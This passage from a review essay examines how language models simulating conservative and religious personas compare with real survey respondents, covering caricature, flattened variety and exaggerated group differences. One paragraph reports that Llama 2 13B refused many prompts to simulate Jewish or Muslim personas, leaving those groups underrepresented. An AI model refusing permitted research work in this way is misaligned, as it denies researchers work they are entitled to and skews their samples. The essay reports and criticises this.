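*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used newer models and more detailed personas. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B judged 131 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models answered as 500 personas, which combined age, gender, country, social class, personality and one of four political positions (left or right, and libertarian or authoritarian). Each answer contained about 250 words of reasoning and a rating from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are).

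In three of the four models, authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most and libertarian-left personas least. The exception was Qwen3, which more often blamed the other people in the story. Liu and colleagues also scored positions on six moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty. Conservative personas put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, and liberal personas put more on care and fairness.

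The only comparison with human judgments concerns the overall level of blame. Liu and colleagues chose conflicts on which equal numbers of human annotators had blamed each side, so the human average is 3. Without a persona, GPT-4o averaged 2.86, Claude 2.63, Llama 2.61 and Qwen3 3.15, so three of the models were harder on the narrator than people were. This comparison is uncertain because the annotators judged the original posts, while the models read 200-word versions that GPT-4o had rewritten. Reversing the order of the two options also raised Llama's average with personas from 2.71 to 3.05, slightly past the neutral score of 3.

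The data don't include the annotators' politics, so Liu and colleagues could compare their findings about ideology only with moral foundations theory and earlier psychological research. These comparisons don't establish whether real conservatives blame the narrators of these stories more than real liberals do.

The prompts also encouraged caricature. They required the model's judgment to reflect "every" aspect of the persona's identity, so even a quarrel between flatmates had to involve political ideology. The word "authoritarian" nearly specifies the result on authority, and few conservatives would use it to describe themselves. Some personality descriptions also included politics. The one for low openness describes someone with little imagination or intellect who tends to be conservative, while the one for high openness mentions liberal views. Some of the apparent effect of personality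 may therefore be an effect of politics.

Liu and colleagues then had pairs of personas debate the conflicts, and a language model rated the style of their arguments. Left-wing personas argued more emotionally, which was the most visible difference in style. In the first turn, ratings for emotional appeals averaged 3.22 for the libertarian left and 3.13 for the authoritarian left, but 2.84 for the authoritarian right and 2.81 for the libertarian right. Ratings for appeals to credibility or authority hardly differed, ranging from 2.52 to 2.64. There is no human figure to compare the difference in emotional appeals with.

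### A dilemma with human answers

*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated conservatives with real ones, which required using choices instead of free text. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Hundreds of thousands of participants also answered questions about themselves, including their politics. Kim and colleagues gave 10,000 such accident dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model, with label personas such as "a conservative person" and "a progressive person".

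The researchers calculated nine preferences, such as sparing the young or people of higher social status, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Human conservatives and progressives hardly differed, but GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, a distance that combines the differences on all nine preferences. The personas differed especially on social status, with the conservative persona favouring people of higher status and the progressive persona favouring people of lower status. Every human group favoured people of higher status on average.

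This result does not match how the human participants responded, although it fits moral foundations theory well, since conservatives are supposed to care more about rank. Kim and colleagues also note that it resembles earlier findings on authority. If the researchers had checked GPT-4o only against the theory, as in most of the work on written arguments, they could have counted a clear exaggeration as a success.

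In this case, GPT-4o simulated progressives less accurately than conservatives. Its progressive persona was 1.16 away from human progressives, and its conservative persona was 0.90 away from human conservatives. Without a persona, its distance from people in general was 0.85. GPT-3.5's conservative persona was slightly less accurate than its progressive one (1.08 against 0.99). As a conservative, Llama 2 gave a usable answer to only 7 percent of the dilemmas, so its results mean little. Choices about car accidents also barely involve purity.

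### Measuring caricature in text

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed a measure of caricature in free text that relies on neither a theory of morality nor a dictionary. They start from the idea that a caricature makes its subject recognisable by exaggerating what sets it apart. A simulation therefore counts as a caricature only if its text is both distinguishable from what the model writes for an unspecified person and focused on the persona's typical traits at the expense of the topic. Being recognisable is not a fault by itself, because real groups do differ.

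The main test used GPT-4 with 15 personas, including a conservative, a liberal and a moderate. The prompt asked for a comment that such a person had posted to an online forum, and the model wrote 100 comments for each persona and topic. For a conservative writing about personal care and style, the measurement works as follows:

1. The model writes two sets of comparison texts. In one, "a person" comments on personal care. In the other, a conservative posts a comment and the prompt names no topic.
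2. A program converts the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a classifier learns to tell the conservative's comments on personal care from those of the unspecified person. If it does no better than chance on comments it has not seen, the simulation is not a caricature and the test stops.
3. A statistical comparison of the two sets from the first step finds the words typical of each. The conservative's words include "government", "values", "responsibility" and "traditional", and the topic's words include "skincare", "products" and "confidence".
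4. These words define the two ends of a line. The program measures how close the conservative's comments on personal care are to the conservative end, and rescales the result.

The rescaled result is the exaggeration score:

> score = (conservative on the topic − person on the topic) ÷ (conservative without a topic − person on the topic)

A score of 0 means the simulated conservative writes about skincare much as anyone else would. A score of 1 means the comment is as close to the conservative end as one written with no topic. If the three positions on the line were 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, in the order they first appear in the formula, the score would be 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6.

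The classifier could distinguish every persona from the unspecified person more often than chance. The five personas with the highest exaggeration scores in the forum setting were the conservative, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic and Middle-Eastern ones. The conservative was also in the top five when GPT-4 answered survey questions in an interview. Political personas generally scored high, while "man" and "woman" scored low. In a third setting, which imitated Twitter, Republican personas scored higher on average than Democratic ones, though topics related to race produced relatively high scores for Democrats.

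General topics, such as health or relationships, led to more caricature than specific ones, such as how to overcome a fear of driving. Uncontroversial topics also led to more caricature than controversial ones, and this difference was largest for the conservative and liberal personas. When GPT-4 had little to discuss, it seems to have written about the persona's identity instead. This is a practical reason to ask simulated conservatives about a particular case rather than about morality in general.

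Unlike γ, the exaggeration score uses no human data, so Cheng and colleagues could not say how often real conservatives bring up government when they discuss their health, as some surely do. The score can also miss extreme opinions, because a simulated conservative who demands prison for every woman who has an abortion may stay on topic and score low. Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem with the "woman" persona, which got low scores even though its comments were about vacuum cleaners and skin products when it was given no topic.

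Researchers have continued to use the test, but not always on better models. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating many people, repeated it with GPT-3.5-turbo, which is older than GPT-4. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) built on the idea to study how partisan statements in personas polarise a simulated social network.

### Reactions to politicians' posts

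A newer study, *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026), gave personas real political messages and compared the results with polls. The open model gpt-oss-20b judged 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties: Pedro Sánchez on the centre-left, Alberto Núñez Feijóo on the centre-right and Santiago Abascal on the radical right. The 791 personas had biographies and value profiles but no political label. In a separate prompt, each persona placed itself on a left-right scale.

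Yeste and colleagues gave the model every post four times, once without an author and once under each leader's name. They scored rejection as −1, a neutral reaction as 0 and support as 1, and measured how much each name changed the reaction to the same text. They then ranked the leaders by this change and compared the ranking with the leaders' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, by 175,764 respondents in 48 monthly polls. The table gives the change for personas first and the human rating second.

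| Group | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.05 / 6.23 | −0.12 / 2.83 | −0.29 / 1.40 |
| Centre | −0.12 / 3.19 | −0.12 / 4.26 | −0.20 / 2.82 |
| Right | −0.13 / 2.33 | −0.05 / 5.82 | −0.07 / 5.43 |

The order of the leaders is the same for personas and people in all three groups, although the personas in the centre barely separate Sánchez from Feijóo. The two measures have different scales, so comparing them cannot show whether the personas exaggerate. Putting three well-known politicians in the right order is also fairly easy and requires only a crude knowledge of Spanish politics.

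The match was least reliable for the right. The order agreed with that of right-wing respondents in every poll up to December 2024, but in only 4 of the 20 polls since then, as Abascal overtook Feijóo among these respondents. The model's training data end in June 2024, so its information on the Spanish right may be out of date. At the far right of the scale, respondents rated Abascal at least as highly as Feijóo over the whole period, while the few personas there still rated Feijóo higher, so if anything these personas were too moderate.

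For each post, the model also wrote two short texts in the persona's role, but Yeste and colleagues did not analyse them. It is therefore unclear whether the right-wing personas rejected posts for the reasons that right-wing Spaniards would give.

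## Simulations of religious respondents

No published study appears to have asked religious personas about purity, authority, sexual morality or obedience and compared their scores with those of real members of the same religion. Most claims about how models portray "religious" morality are therefore inferred from political personas. Believers resemble conservatives in scoring higher on the binding foundations, including in a Muslim sample that *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites, but a model that portrays conservatives accurately could still misrepresent believers. Existing comparisons with real believers cover the related subjects of abortion, confidence in one's own beliefs, and general social attitudes.

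### Abortion

In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 a question from the 2020 American National Election Studies about when the law should permit abortion. Their 395 personas covered the combinations of sex, race, education and religion that occur in the survey. One was a Hispanic Roman Catholic man with a graduate degree.

When the personas specified only sex, race and education, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the personas also named a religion, the most common answer was that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest, or when the woman's life is in danger.

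Li and colleagues don't report answers by religion, but their survey totals put an upper limit on how many religious respondents held this view. Of the 6,475 respondents, 4,270 named a religion, and 1,463 chose the answer that would allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger. Even if all 1,463 were religious, they would make up only 34 percent of the religious respondents. Adding the 627 people who wanted to ban abortion completely raises the maximum to 49 percent. These limits are approximate because the counts are unweighted. In GPT-4's simulation, the restrictive answer was the most common across all personas, including the atheists and the unaffiliated, and it was presumably even more common among the religious ones. GPT-4 therefore seems to have exaggerated how conservative religious respondents are on abortion.

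The full personas did not predict individuals well either. Li and colleagues define accuracy as the chance that a simulated answer matches that of a randomly chosen real person with the same four traits. GPT-4 scored 0.49. Half of the real respondents chose "always", so a model that gave this answer for everyone would have done about as well.

A higher score would not clearly have been better, because a model can raise this kind of accuracy by understating disagreement within a group. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a question, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 0.60, while one that reproduces the split scores 0.60² + 0.40², or 0.52. On the abortion question, a model that exactly reproduced the survey's distribution of answers would have scored 0.44, less than GPT-4's score.

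GPT-4 did understate how much people within each group disagreed. For about 80 percent of the personas, it put more than 95 percent of the probability on one answer, but in only 40 percent of the real groups did more than 95 percent of members give the same answer. Even the 40 percent is probably too high, because the 6,475 people were spread over 395 groups, so many groups had only a few members, and any group with one member counts as unanimous.

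*Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2025) studied how women feel after an abortion. The researchers created 627 personas with the same overall mix of ages, races, religions and other traits as 627 American clinic patients who had completed a questionnaire on abortion stigma. Five models, including GPT-5.4, answered the questionnaire for each persona. The researchers then estimated how much each trait raised or lowered the scores with the other traits held constant. The table gives some of these differences in scale points. The scale for worries about judgment runs from 0 to 3, and the other two run from 0 to 4.

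| Difference | Real women | GPT-5.4 | OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judgment, very religious minus somewhat religious | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Worries about others' judgment, very religious minus somewhat religious | −0.02 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Condemnation by the community, very religious minus somewhat religious | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Self-judgment, Catholic minus no religion | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
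| Condemnation by the community, Catholic minus no religion | 0.28 | 1.40 | 0.76 |

The models mostly predicted the direction of differences correctly but misjudged their size, in one case by a factor of five. Very religious women worried no more about what others would think than somewhat religious women did, but all five models simulated them as more worried. Overall, the simulated women judged themselves less harshly than the real women did. GPT-5.4's average self-judgment score was 40 percent of the maximum, compared with 50 percent for the real women. GPT-5.4 also tied self-judgment too closely to religion.

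The models flattened differences among the women here too. Llama-3.1-8B gave every very religious persona the highest possible score for having to keep the abortion secret from her family. When asked whether they had withheld information about the abortion from someone close, 36 percent of the real women said "never", but none of the five models gave that answer for any persona.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of religious personas on a sexual or reproductive subject, but it is still indirect, because feeling judged is different from believing that abortion is wrong. The real sample also consists entirely of women who had abortions, so it leaves out devout women who would never consider one. A model prompted with "very religious" may be simulating those women.

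### Belief and doubt

A persona can match believers at the start of a survey and still react differently later. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as 1,004 real participants, most of them American Christians. The original participants had rated their confidence in a religious or scientific belief from 1 to 7, imagined that a trusted expert who shared the belief called its workings "unknown" or "a mystery", and then rated their confidence again.

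People's initial confidence in their religious beliefs averaged 5.39, and the models matched this well, with averages from 5.08 to 5.49. After the wording "a mystery", people's average fell by 0.61 points, while the models' changes ranged from a drop of 0.25 to a rise of 0.09. The models came somewhat closer with the word "unknown", when their averages fell by 0.12 to 0.63 and people's again fell by 0.61.

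"A mystery" lowered people's confidence in scientific beliefs by 1.13 points and the models' by between 1.01 and 1.58. The models therefore reproduced the effect of an expert's ignorance on scientific beliefs but showed little of it for religious ones. The simulated believers fit a common idea of religion in which people welcome mystery and don't doubt. Real believers also tolerated mystery better in religion than in science, but it still lowered their confidence somewhat. Guan suggests that the pattern may come from how people write about religion, or from later training that teaches models to treat faith with respect.

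A researcher who had compared only the first ratings would have called this simulation a success. The result is also indirectly relevant to authority, because it concerns how far a believer's confidence depends on an expert, but we can't infer from it how a simulated Catholic would respond to a bishop.

### Accuracy by religion

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) has the only breakdown by religion that compares answers with and without a persona. The study used 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and two fairly weak open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B. Each persona combined up to eight traits of a real respondent, including religion. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the real respondent's. Random guessing would match about 27 percent.

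| Group | People | Llama-2, no persona | Llama-2, persona | Qwen3, no persona | Qwen3, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Atheist" | 1,072 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 39.6 | 40.5 |
| Catholic | 532 | 38.0 | 37.2 | 38.8 | 39.5 |
| Protestant | 452 | 38.3 | 36.9 | 39.3 | 39.5 |
| Other Christian | 95 | 36.3 | 34.0 | 37.1 | 38.5 |
| Jewish | 46 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 40.4 | 39.8 |
| Buddhist | 27 | 34.7 | 36.0 | 40.9 | 38.3 |

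The personas made almost no difference. None of the changes in this table is statistically significant, and for most groups their direction differs between the two models. Figures for such small groups can mean very little. With 27 Buddhists and 31 questions, there are about 840 answers, so Qwen3's drop of 2.6 points amounts to about 22 answers. The Hindu, Muslim and Orthodox Christian groups were even smaller, with 14 to 16 people each.

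The "atheist" group is suspiciously large, at nearly half the sample. In the election survey that Li and colleagues used, only 5 percent of people called themselves atheists, and another 22 percent said they were "nothing in particular". Taday Morocho and colleagues probably labeled everyone without a denomination "atheist". If their prompts used the same word, the simulation treated many people with vague or private beliefs as atheists.

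The questions also hardly deal with morality. They cover trust, confidence in institutions, immigration and politics. A few are about religion, such as how often the person attends services, but none is about sex, abortion or obedience. The results therefore can't show whether a Catholic persona exaggerates Catholics' concern for purity. They suggest that a religious label has little effect on answers to questions where religion hardly matters, at least in small models.

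There is less evidence from outside the United States. In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) compared several models' answers with Pew Research Center surveys from 12 countries and territories in India, East Asia and Southeast Asia. Their representativeness score is higher the less the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. On a question with four answers, a model that put everyone one step too high would score 67 percent. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.2 percent on questions that don't mention religion and 90.2 percent on those that do, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6 and 89.9 percent. For both models, the average error was about twice as large on the questions that mention religion.

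Shankar and colleagues describe religion as the models' weakest subject, but in their breakdown GPT-4o-mini did worse on demographic questions (88.8 percent), and Gemini did slightly worse on miscellaneous questions (89.5 percent). The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ignores the order of the answers, barely differed between religious and other questions. The researchers also identified religious questions by searching for the words "religion" and "religious", so a question about prayer or rebirth that used neither word would have counted as non-religious.

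More importantly, the personas specified a country but no religion. The researchers used the prompt "You are a citizen of" India or Thailand and compared the answers with those of the whole nation. Because Hindus are a large majority in India, a good score there mainly reflects their views and could hide serious errors about Indian Muslims. A separate test gives some reason to suspect such errors. GPT-4o-mini tended to treat negative descriptions of Sunni and Shia Muslims as more plausible than positive ones, and did the reverse for Hindus and Sikhs.

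### One emotion per faith

*Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) directly examined stereotypes of several faiths, but had no believers to compare them with. The study used 7,586 short descriptions of emotional events that people had reported in an earlier survey, such as a betrayal by friends or the death of a grandmother. Seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, named the main emotion that a given persona would feel. The 18 religious personas combined each of six groups (Jews, Catholics, Protestants, Muslims, Buddhists and Hindus) with one of the words "devout", "practicing" and "cultural". There was also one non-religious persona.

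Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues identified stereotypes by how often a model repeated the same answer. If a model gives a persona the same emotion for thousands of unrelated events, it is responding to the religion more than to the event. By this standard, Buddhists were stereotyped most, since all the models strongly tended to give them compassion. For Jews, Llama 3 8B most often answered with "kvetch", a Yiddish word for complaining. The Llama 2 models often gave Hindus *ahimsa* (non-violence), which is a principle and not an emotion, while the Llama 3 models gave them *krodha* (anger). Two generations of models from the same company thus gave nearly opposite answers, which cannot both reflect what Hindus actually feel. Christians received a wider range of emotions.

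The researchers set the temperature to 0, which probably made the answers more uniform because each model always gave its most likely answer. If a model had put 40 percent of its probability on compassion and 35 percent on anger, only compassion would have appeared in the results. The models could have represented a more varied group of Buddhists than the counts suggest.

Some models often refused to simulate people of certain faiths. Llama 2 13B refused 56 percent of prompts with Jewish personas and 32 percent with Muslim personas, but only 6 percent with Catholic ones. Such refusals would leave Jews and Muslims underrepresented in a silicon sample. Refusals were rare in the larger Llama 3 model, and GPT-4o had none. GPT-4o also showed only small differences between the faiths, except for Buddhists, so these stereotypes may be a poor guide to current models.

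### Secular defaults

Many people expect religious personas to fail because the models seem secular by default. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the default opinions of models from 2022 and earlier with those of 60 American demographic groups. Models not trained on human feedback were closest to moderates and, among religious groups, to Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback had shifted towards the opinions of liberal and well-educated people.

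Two studies from 2026 examine how current models respond by default when people ask for advice. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) used the AllFaith benchmark to put 150 everyday questions about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty to 27 models. Only about 8 percent of the answers mentioned religion. The researchers also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect answers to such questions to refer to religion, and the typical reply was "maybe".

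The gap is this large partly because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between the survey and the models. In one passage, the paper also reports more religious references in answers about grief than in answers about life's meaning, but it gives the opposite result in its conclusions.

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, asked 20 models for their thoughts on converting between religions, covering all 182 ordered pairs of 14 affiliations. GPT-5.4, one of the 20 models, rated each reply from strongly discouraging to strongly encouraging. On average, the models encouraged joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths more than leaving them. They were least favourable to Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. These results don't fit a simple secular bias, and they suggest that what models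 leave out of ordinary advice doesn't reliably predict how they treat religion when someone brings it up.

Both studies come from researchers with some stake in the subject. Israelsen and colleagues work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and at the B. H. Roberts Foundation. Both institutions also took part in the AllFaith study, which the foundation helped to fund, along with Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, which have Baptist, Catholic and Jewish roots. It would be good to see a secular group repeat the results, though these affiliations are no reason to dismiss them.

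A model with secular defaults may still simulate religious respondents well, because a persona prompt tells it to answer as somebody else. When the models in Guan's study answered for themselves, they rated their confidence in religious beliefs between 2.10 and 3.38. When given a participant's profile, they came within about a third of a point of the human average. The simulated believers then held to their beliefs too firmly after the expert spoke, which is the opposite of the error a secular bias would produce. A default close to the target group doesn't guarantee an accurate simulation either. GPT-3's default answers were already fairly conservative, and the conservative label pushed them too far.

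### What "Catholic" leaves out

A label such as "Catholic" or "Protestant" gives a model very little information about a person. "Protestant" covers both strict Baptists and liberal Lutherans, and "Catholic" covers people in Warsaw, Manila and Boston, whether they attend mass every morning or rarely. The label also doesn't show whether the person grew up in the church, and about 35 percent of American adults have left the religion of their childhood, according to a Pew survey that Israelsen and colleagues cite.

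Among the real women who answered the abortion stigma questionnaire, Catholics scored 0.21 points higher on self-judgment than women with no religion, while the difference between very religious women and those who were not religious at all was 0.53 points. A persona that names the denomination but not the degree of commitment therefore leaves out the more important fact, and the model has to infer it. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues varied commitment across three levels, and the Llama 3 models' responses changed with it. For example, the models used Arabic words for humility and awe before God more often for devout Muslims than for "cultural" Muslims. The Llama 2 models hardly distinguished the three levels for Jews.

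Dissent from doctrine is harder to put into a prompt. The Catholic Church teaches that abortion is always gravely wrong, and the closest answer to that position in the 2020 election survey is "By law, abortion should never be permitted." Of the 6,475 respondents, 1,600 were Catholic, but only 627 respondents of any religion chose that answer. Even if all 627 were Catholic, at least 60 percent of the Catholics in the survey did not choose the answer closest to their church's teaching. The true share must be higher, since some Protestants surely chose it too.

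Models learn from catechisms, sermons and news reports about bishops as well as from what ordinary Catholics write. The word "Catholic" could therefore easily elicit Church teaching rather than members' opinions, which would misrepresent most Catholics. GPT-4 does not seem to have repeated the teaching. Once the personas had a religion, it favoured the answer with exceptions for rape, incest and danger to life. That is a familiar position among American conservatives but not Catholic teaching, so the religious label may have worked partly as a political one.

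Researchers could test whether a model distinguishes a church's teaching from its members' views by asking each persona what its church teaches about abortion and what its own view is. Many real Catholics would give two different answers. If simulated Catholics nearly always gave the same answer to both questions, the model would be failing to make that distinction.

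## Comparisons with large social surveys

National surveys record the politics of thousands of people, along with each person's answers to dozens of questions. Researchers can use this data to match every simulated respondent to a real one and to see which opinions occur together in the same person. Much of this work uses the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked American opinion since 1972, and the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries.

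### Predicting one person's answer

Chen and colleagues took ten questions from the GSS, on subjects such as gender roles, abortion, the death penalty and confidence in banks. They took another sixteen from the World Values Survey, answered in 63 countries, on subjects such as corruption, immigration and the importance of God. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B each simulated about 100 real respondents per question. The American personas included age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The international ones included age, sex, education, country and type of settlement. Neither included religion, so the study tests political personas but not religious ones.

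A model's accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how well a much simpler method would do. The main comparison was with a lookup table built from half of the real respondents and tested on the other half. For a conservative white woman with a high school diploma, the table gives the most common answer among real respondents who share all those traits. If there are fewer than 20 of them, it matches on only race and education.

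No model was more accurate than the table. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9 percent of the time, and the models were right between 49.6 and 58.9 percent of the time. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2 percent. On the international questions, the table scored about 39 percent and the models scored between 17 and 28 percent.

The international result overstates the models' errors because many of the questions have ten-point scales, on which a 9 in place of a 10 counts as wrong. In scale points, the models' average error was only 5 to 18 percent larger than the table's. A likely reason the models miss more often is that the most common human answer to some questions, such as one about fare-dodging, is at the end of the scale. The table gives that answer, while the models may choose milder numbers.

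The comparison also favours the table, which contains thousands of real answers to the question it is predicting, while the models had none. A model might still be useful for a question that nobody has asked yet, because researchers can't build a table without such data. But if the data exist, having one of these models imitate the respondents one by one seems to have no benefit.

*Answering the persona, not the person* attributes this failure to the models answering as a typical person with each profile would, which is good for estimating averages but misses how individuals differ. The study estimated these typical answers and compared them with the models' answers. The correlation was 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, higher than the 0.44 for real people's answers. The models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the particular person behind each persona.

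One question in that study was whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn. The personas listed 21 personal values, including following rules and following traditions. Across all 15 questions, these values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70 percent in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third among real people. The value closest in meaning to the question tended to be the strongest predictor. A simulated respondent who cares about following rules will therefore probably also want obedient children, whereas the two are less closely linked in real people.

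### Asking for probabilities

Chen and colleagues also tried asking the model how likely a person with the given profile is to choose each answer. This should help because if the model always gives its most likely answer, the results don't show any disagreement among people with the same profile.

The table compares the two prompts. Divergence measures how far the overall distribution of simulated answers is from the human one (0 means identical). The last two columns show how much larger η², the share of variation that group membership explains, was in the simulation than among real people. Both columns give medians over many combinations of question and group.

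| Model and survey | Divergence, single answer | Divergence, probabilities | Excess η², single answer | Excess η², probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, American | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.048 | 0.059 |
| Sonnet 4.6, American | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, American | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.031 |
| Sonnet 4.6, international | 0.274 | 0.037 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, international | 0.293 | 0.046 | 0.136 | 0.054 |

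Using probabilities brought the overall distributions much closer to the human ones in every case, but it did not remove the exaggerated influence of group membership. That exaggeration shrank for Llama 3.3 70B and grew slightly for Sonnet on the American questions. The smaller models also had trouble with the format. Llama 3.1 8B gave unusable answers to 85 percent of the international prompts, and Haiku to 40 percent.

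This method is also limited because it gives a separate list of percentages for each question and produces no individual respondents. A researcher who learns that 70 percent of conservatives oppose abortion and 70 percent oppose redistribution still doesn't know how many oppose both.

### How much politics explains

The largest distortions in the American data involved political views. These explained about 10 percent of the variation in how far real people agreed that it is better for the man to work and the woman to look after the home, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5 percent among real people and up to 67 percent in the models. Of the study's questions, the one about gender roles is the closest to a judgment about authority, since the Moral Foundations Questionnaire has a similar item in its authority scale.

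These are extreme cases. The median excess in η² on the American questions was at most about 10 percentage points (see the table above), because it also covers combinations such as happiness and sex. Chen and colleagues calculated η² for only three of the ten American questions (happiness, gender roles and confidence in banks), since they did not treat the answers to the other seven as points on a scale. For those seven they used Cramér's V, which also increased. With Sonnet's single answers, the increase was statistically significant for 22 of the 40 combinations of question and group.

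Such high values of η² could come from exaggerated differences between political groups, too little variation within them, or both. If simulated members of each group disagreed with one another about gender roles as much as real members do, the group averages would have to be about four times as far apart as they really are for politics to explain 60 to 69 percent of the variation. If the averages were correct, the standard deviation within groups would have to be about a quarter of the real one. A gap twice as wide as the real one, combined with half the real standard deviation, would have the same effect.

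On confidence in banks, the simulated respondents' answers must have varied less within political groups than real people's do. The question has three answers, scored from 1 to 3, so the variance cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if half of the respondents choose each extreme. If politics explains 67 percent of the variance in the simulation, at most 0.33 is left within the political groups. Among real people, the within-group variance is about 0.43, assuming that 18 percent have a great deal of confidence in banks and 27 percent have hardly any. The difference is large unless nearly all the simulated respondents gave an extreme answer.

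Bang and colleagues tested whether models exaggerate the difference between parties and whether they lose variety within them. They used 12 questions from the 2024 GSS, on abortion, sexual morality and other subjects. Simulated Democrats and Republicans were 1.39 times as far apart as real ones with Qwen3.8-27B and 1.56 times as far apart with Gemma 4. The standard deviations within parties were 83 percent of the human figures with Qwen and 63 percent with Gemma.

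Exaggeration can also lead a researcher to pick the wrong group. Chen and colleagues checked which group had the most members at the high end of each scale, and Sonnet's single answers identified the wrong one in half of the American cases and 72 percent of the international ones. Some of these mistakes are excusable because the real groups hardly differ, but not those where the simulated groups differ widely. For example, on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real education groups differed by less than 5 percentage points and the simulated ones by 74.

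The international questions offer only a weak test of religious and moral judgment. One asks how important God is in the respondent's life, and another asks whether people depend too much on science and not enough on faith. Two others ask whether it is justifiable to claim benefits one is not entitled to or to avoid a fare, which are matters of honesty more than purity. With Sonnet's single answers, 31 of the 32 combinations of question and group had a significantly inflated η², so at most one combination involving these four questions could be an exception. But the groups were countries and demographic categories, so the result doesn't show how Sonnet would portray Catholics or conservatives. The World Values Survey's questions about whether homosexuality, abortion, divorce and sex before marriage are justifiable would test purity much better, but none of them is among the sixteen.

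### Variety in what people write

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared written answers from 3,200 Americans with those of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all from 2023. Their 16 identities were based on race, gender, age and disability, and included no religious or political groups. The prompt asked the model to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America. The questions covered life with that identity, political issues, and tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

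The measures of variety were how many unusual phrases the answers contained, how far apart the answers were in meaning (calculated in two ways), and how many points of a five-point scale they covered. The models' answers were less varied than people's for all questions and on nearly all measures. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five points.

Some of this gap comes from the design, because all 100 simulated women had the same one-line prompt and could differ only by chance. The study therefore doesn't show how much variety a set of detailed personas would produce. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense and still matched people only in its number of unusual phrases.

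Wang and colleagues argue that flattening is inherent in training because models learn to produce the most likely text, but this isn't quite right. A model trained to predict text receives the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match the real frequencies, so if 60 percent of writers say one thing and 40 percent another, it should learn 60 and 40. The later training that makes a model into an assistant may contribute more to flattening, although the evidence for that is incomplete.

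Wang and colleagues' other main finding is more relevant to conservatives and believers. They had people answer as members of groups they did not belong to, and tested whether the models' answers were closer to these imitations or to what group members wrote about themselves. On questions about what life is like for the group, the models' answers were closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. The effect nearly vanished for tasks such as judging offensive messages. Wang and colleagues suggest that text naming a group often comes from outsiders, since members seldom state their identity before giving an opinion. The same could easily be true of text that uses the words "evangelical" or "conservative", but nobody has run this comparison for those groups.

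The lack of variety was already clear in political simulations from 2023. ChatGPT 3.5 answered as participants in the American National Election Studies and rated its feelings towards social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Real partisans rated their own party about 55 points above the other one, and simulated partisans about 60 points. The standard deviation of this difference was 31 points among real people but only 16 in the simulation. ChatGPT did worse for some groups. Simulated Democrats in particular rated liberals too warmly and conservatives too coldly, and many such ratings were off by 10 to 20 points. Because the simulated answers varied too little, a researcher using them to plan a survey would conclude that 33 people were enough to detect the growth in partisan hostility since 2012, when the real answers called for nearly ten times as many.

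### Which opinions go together

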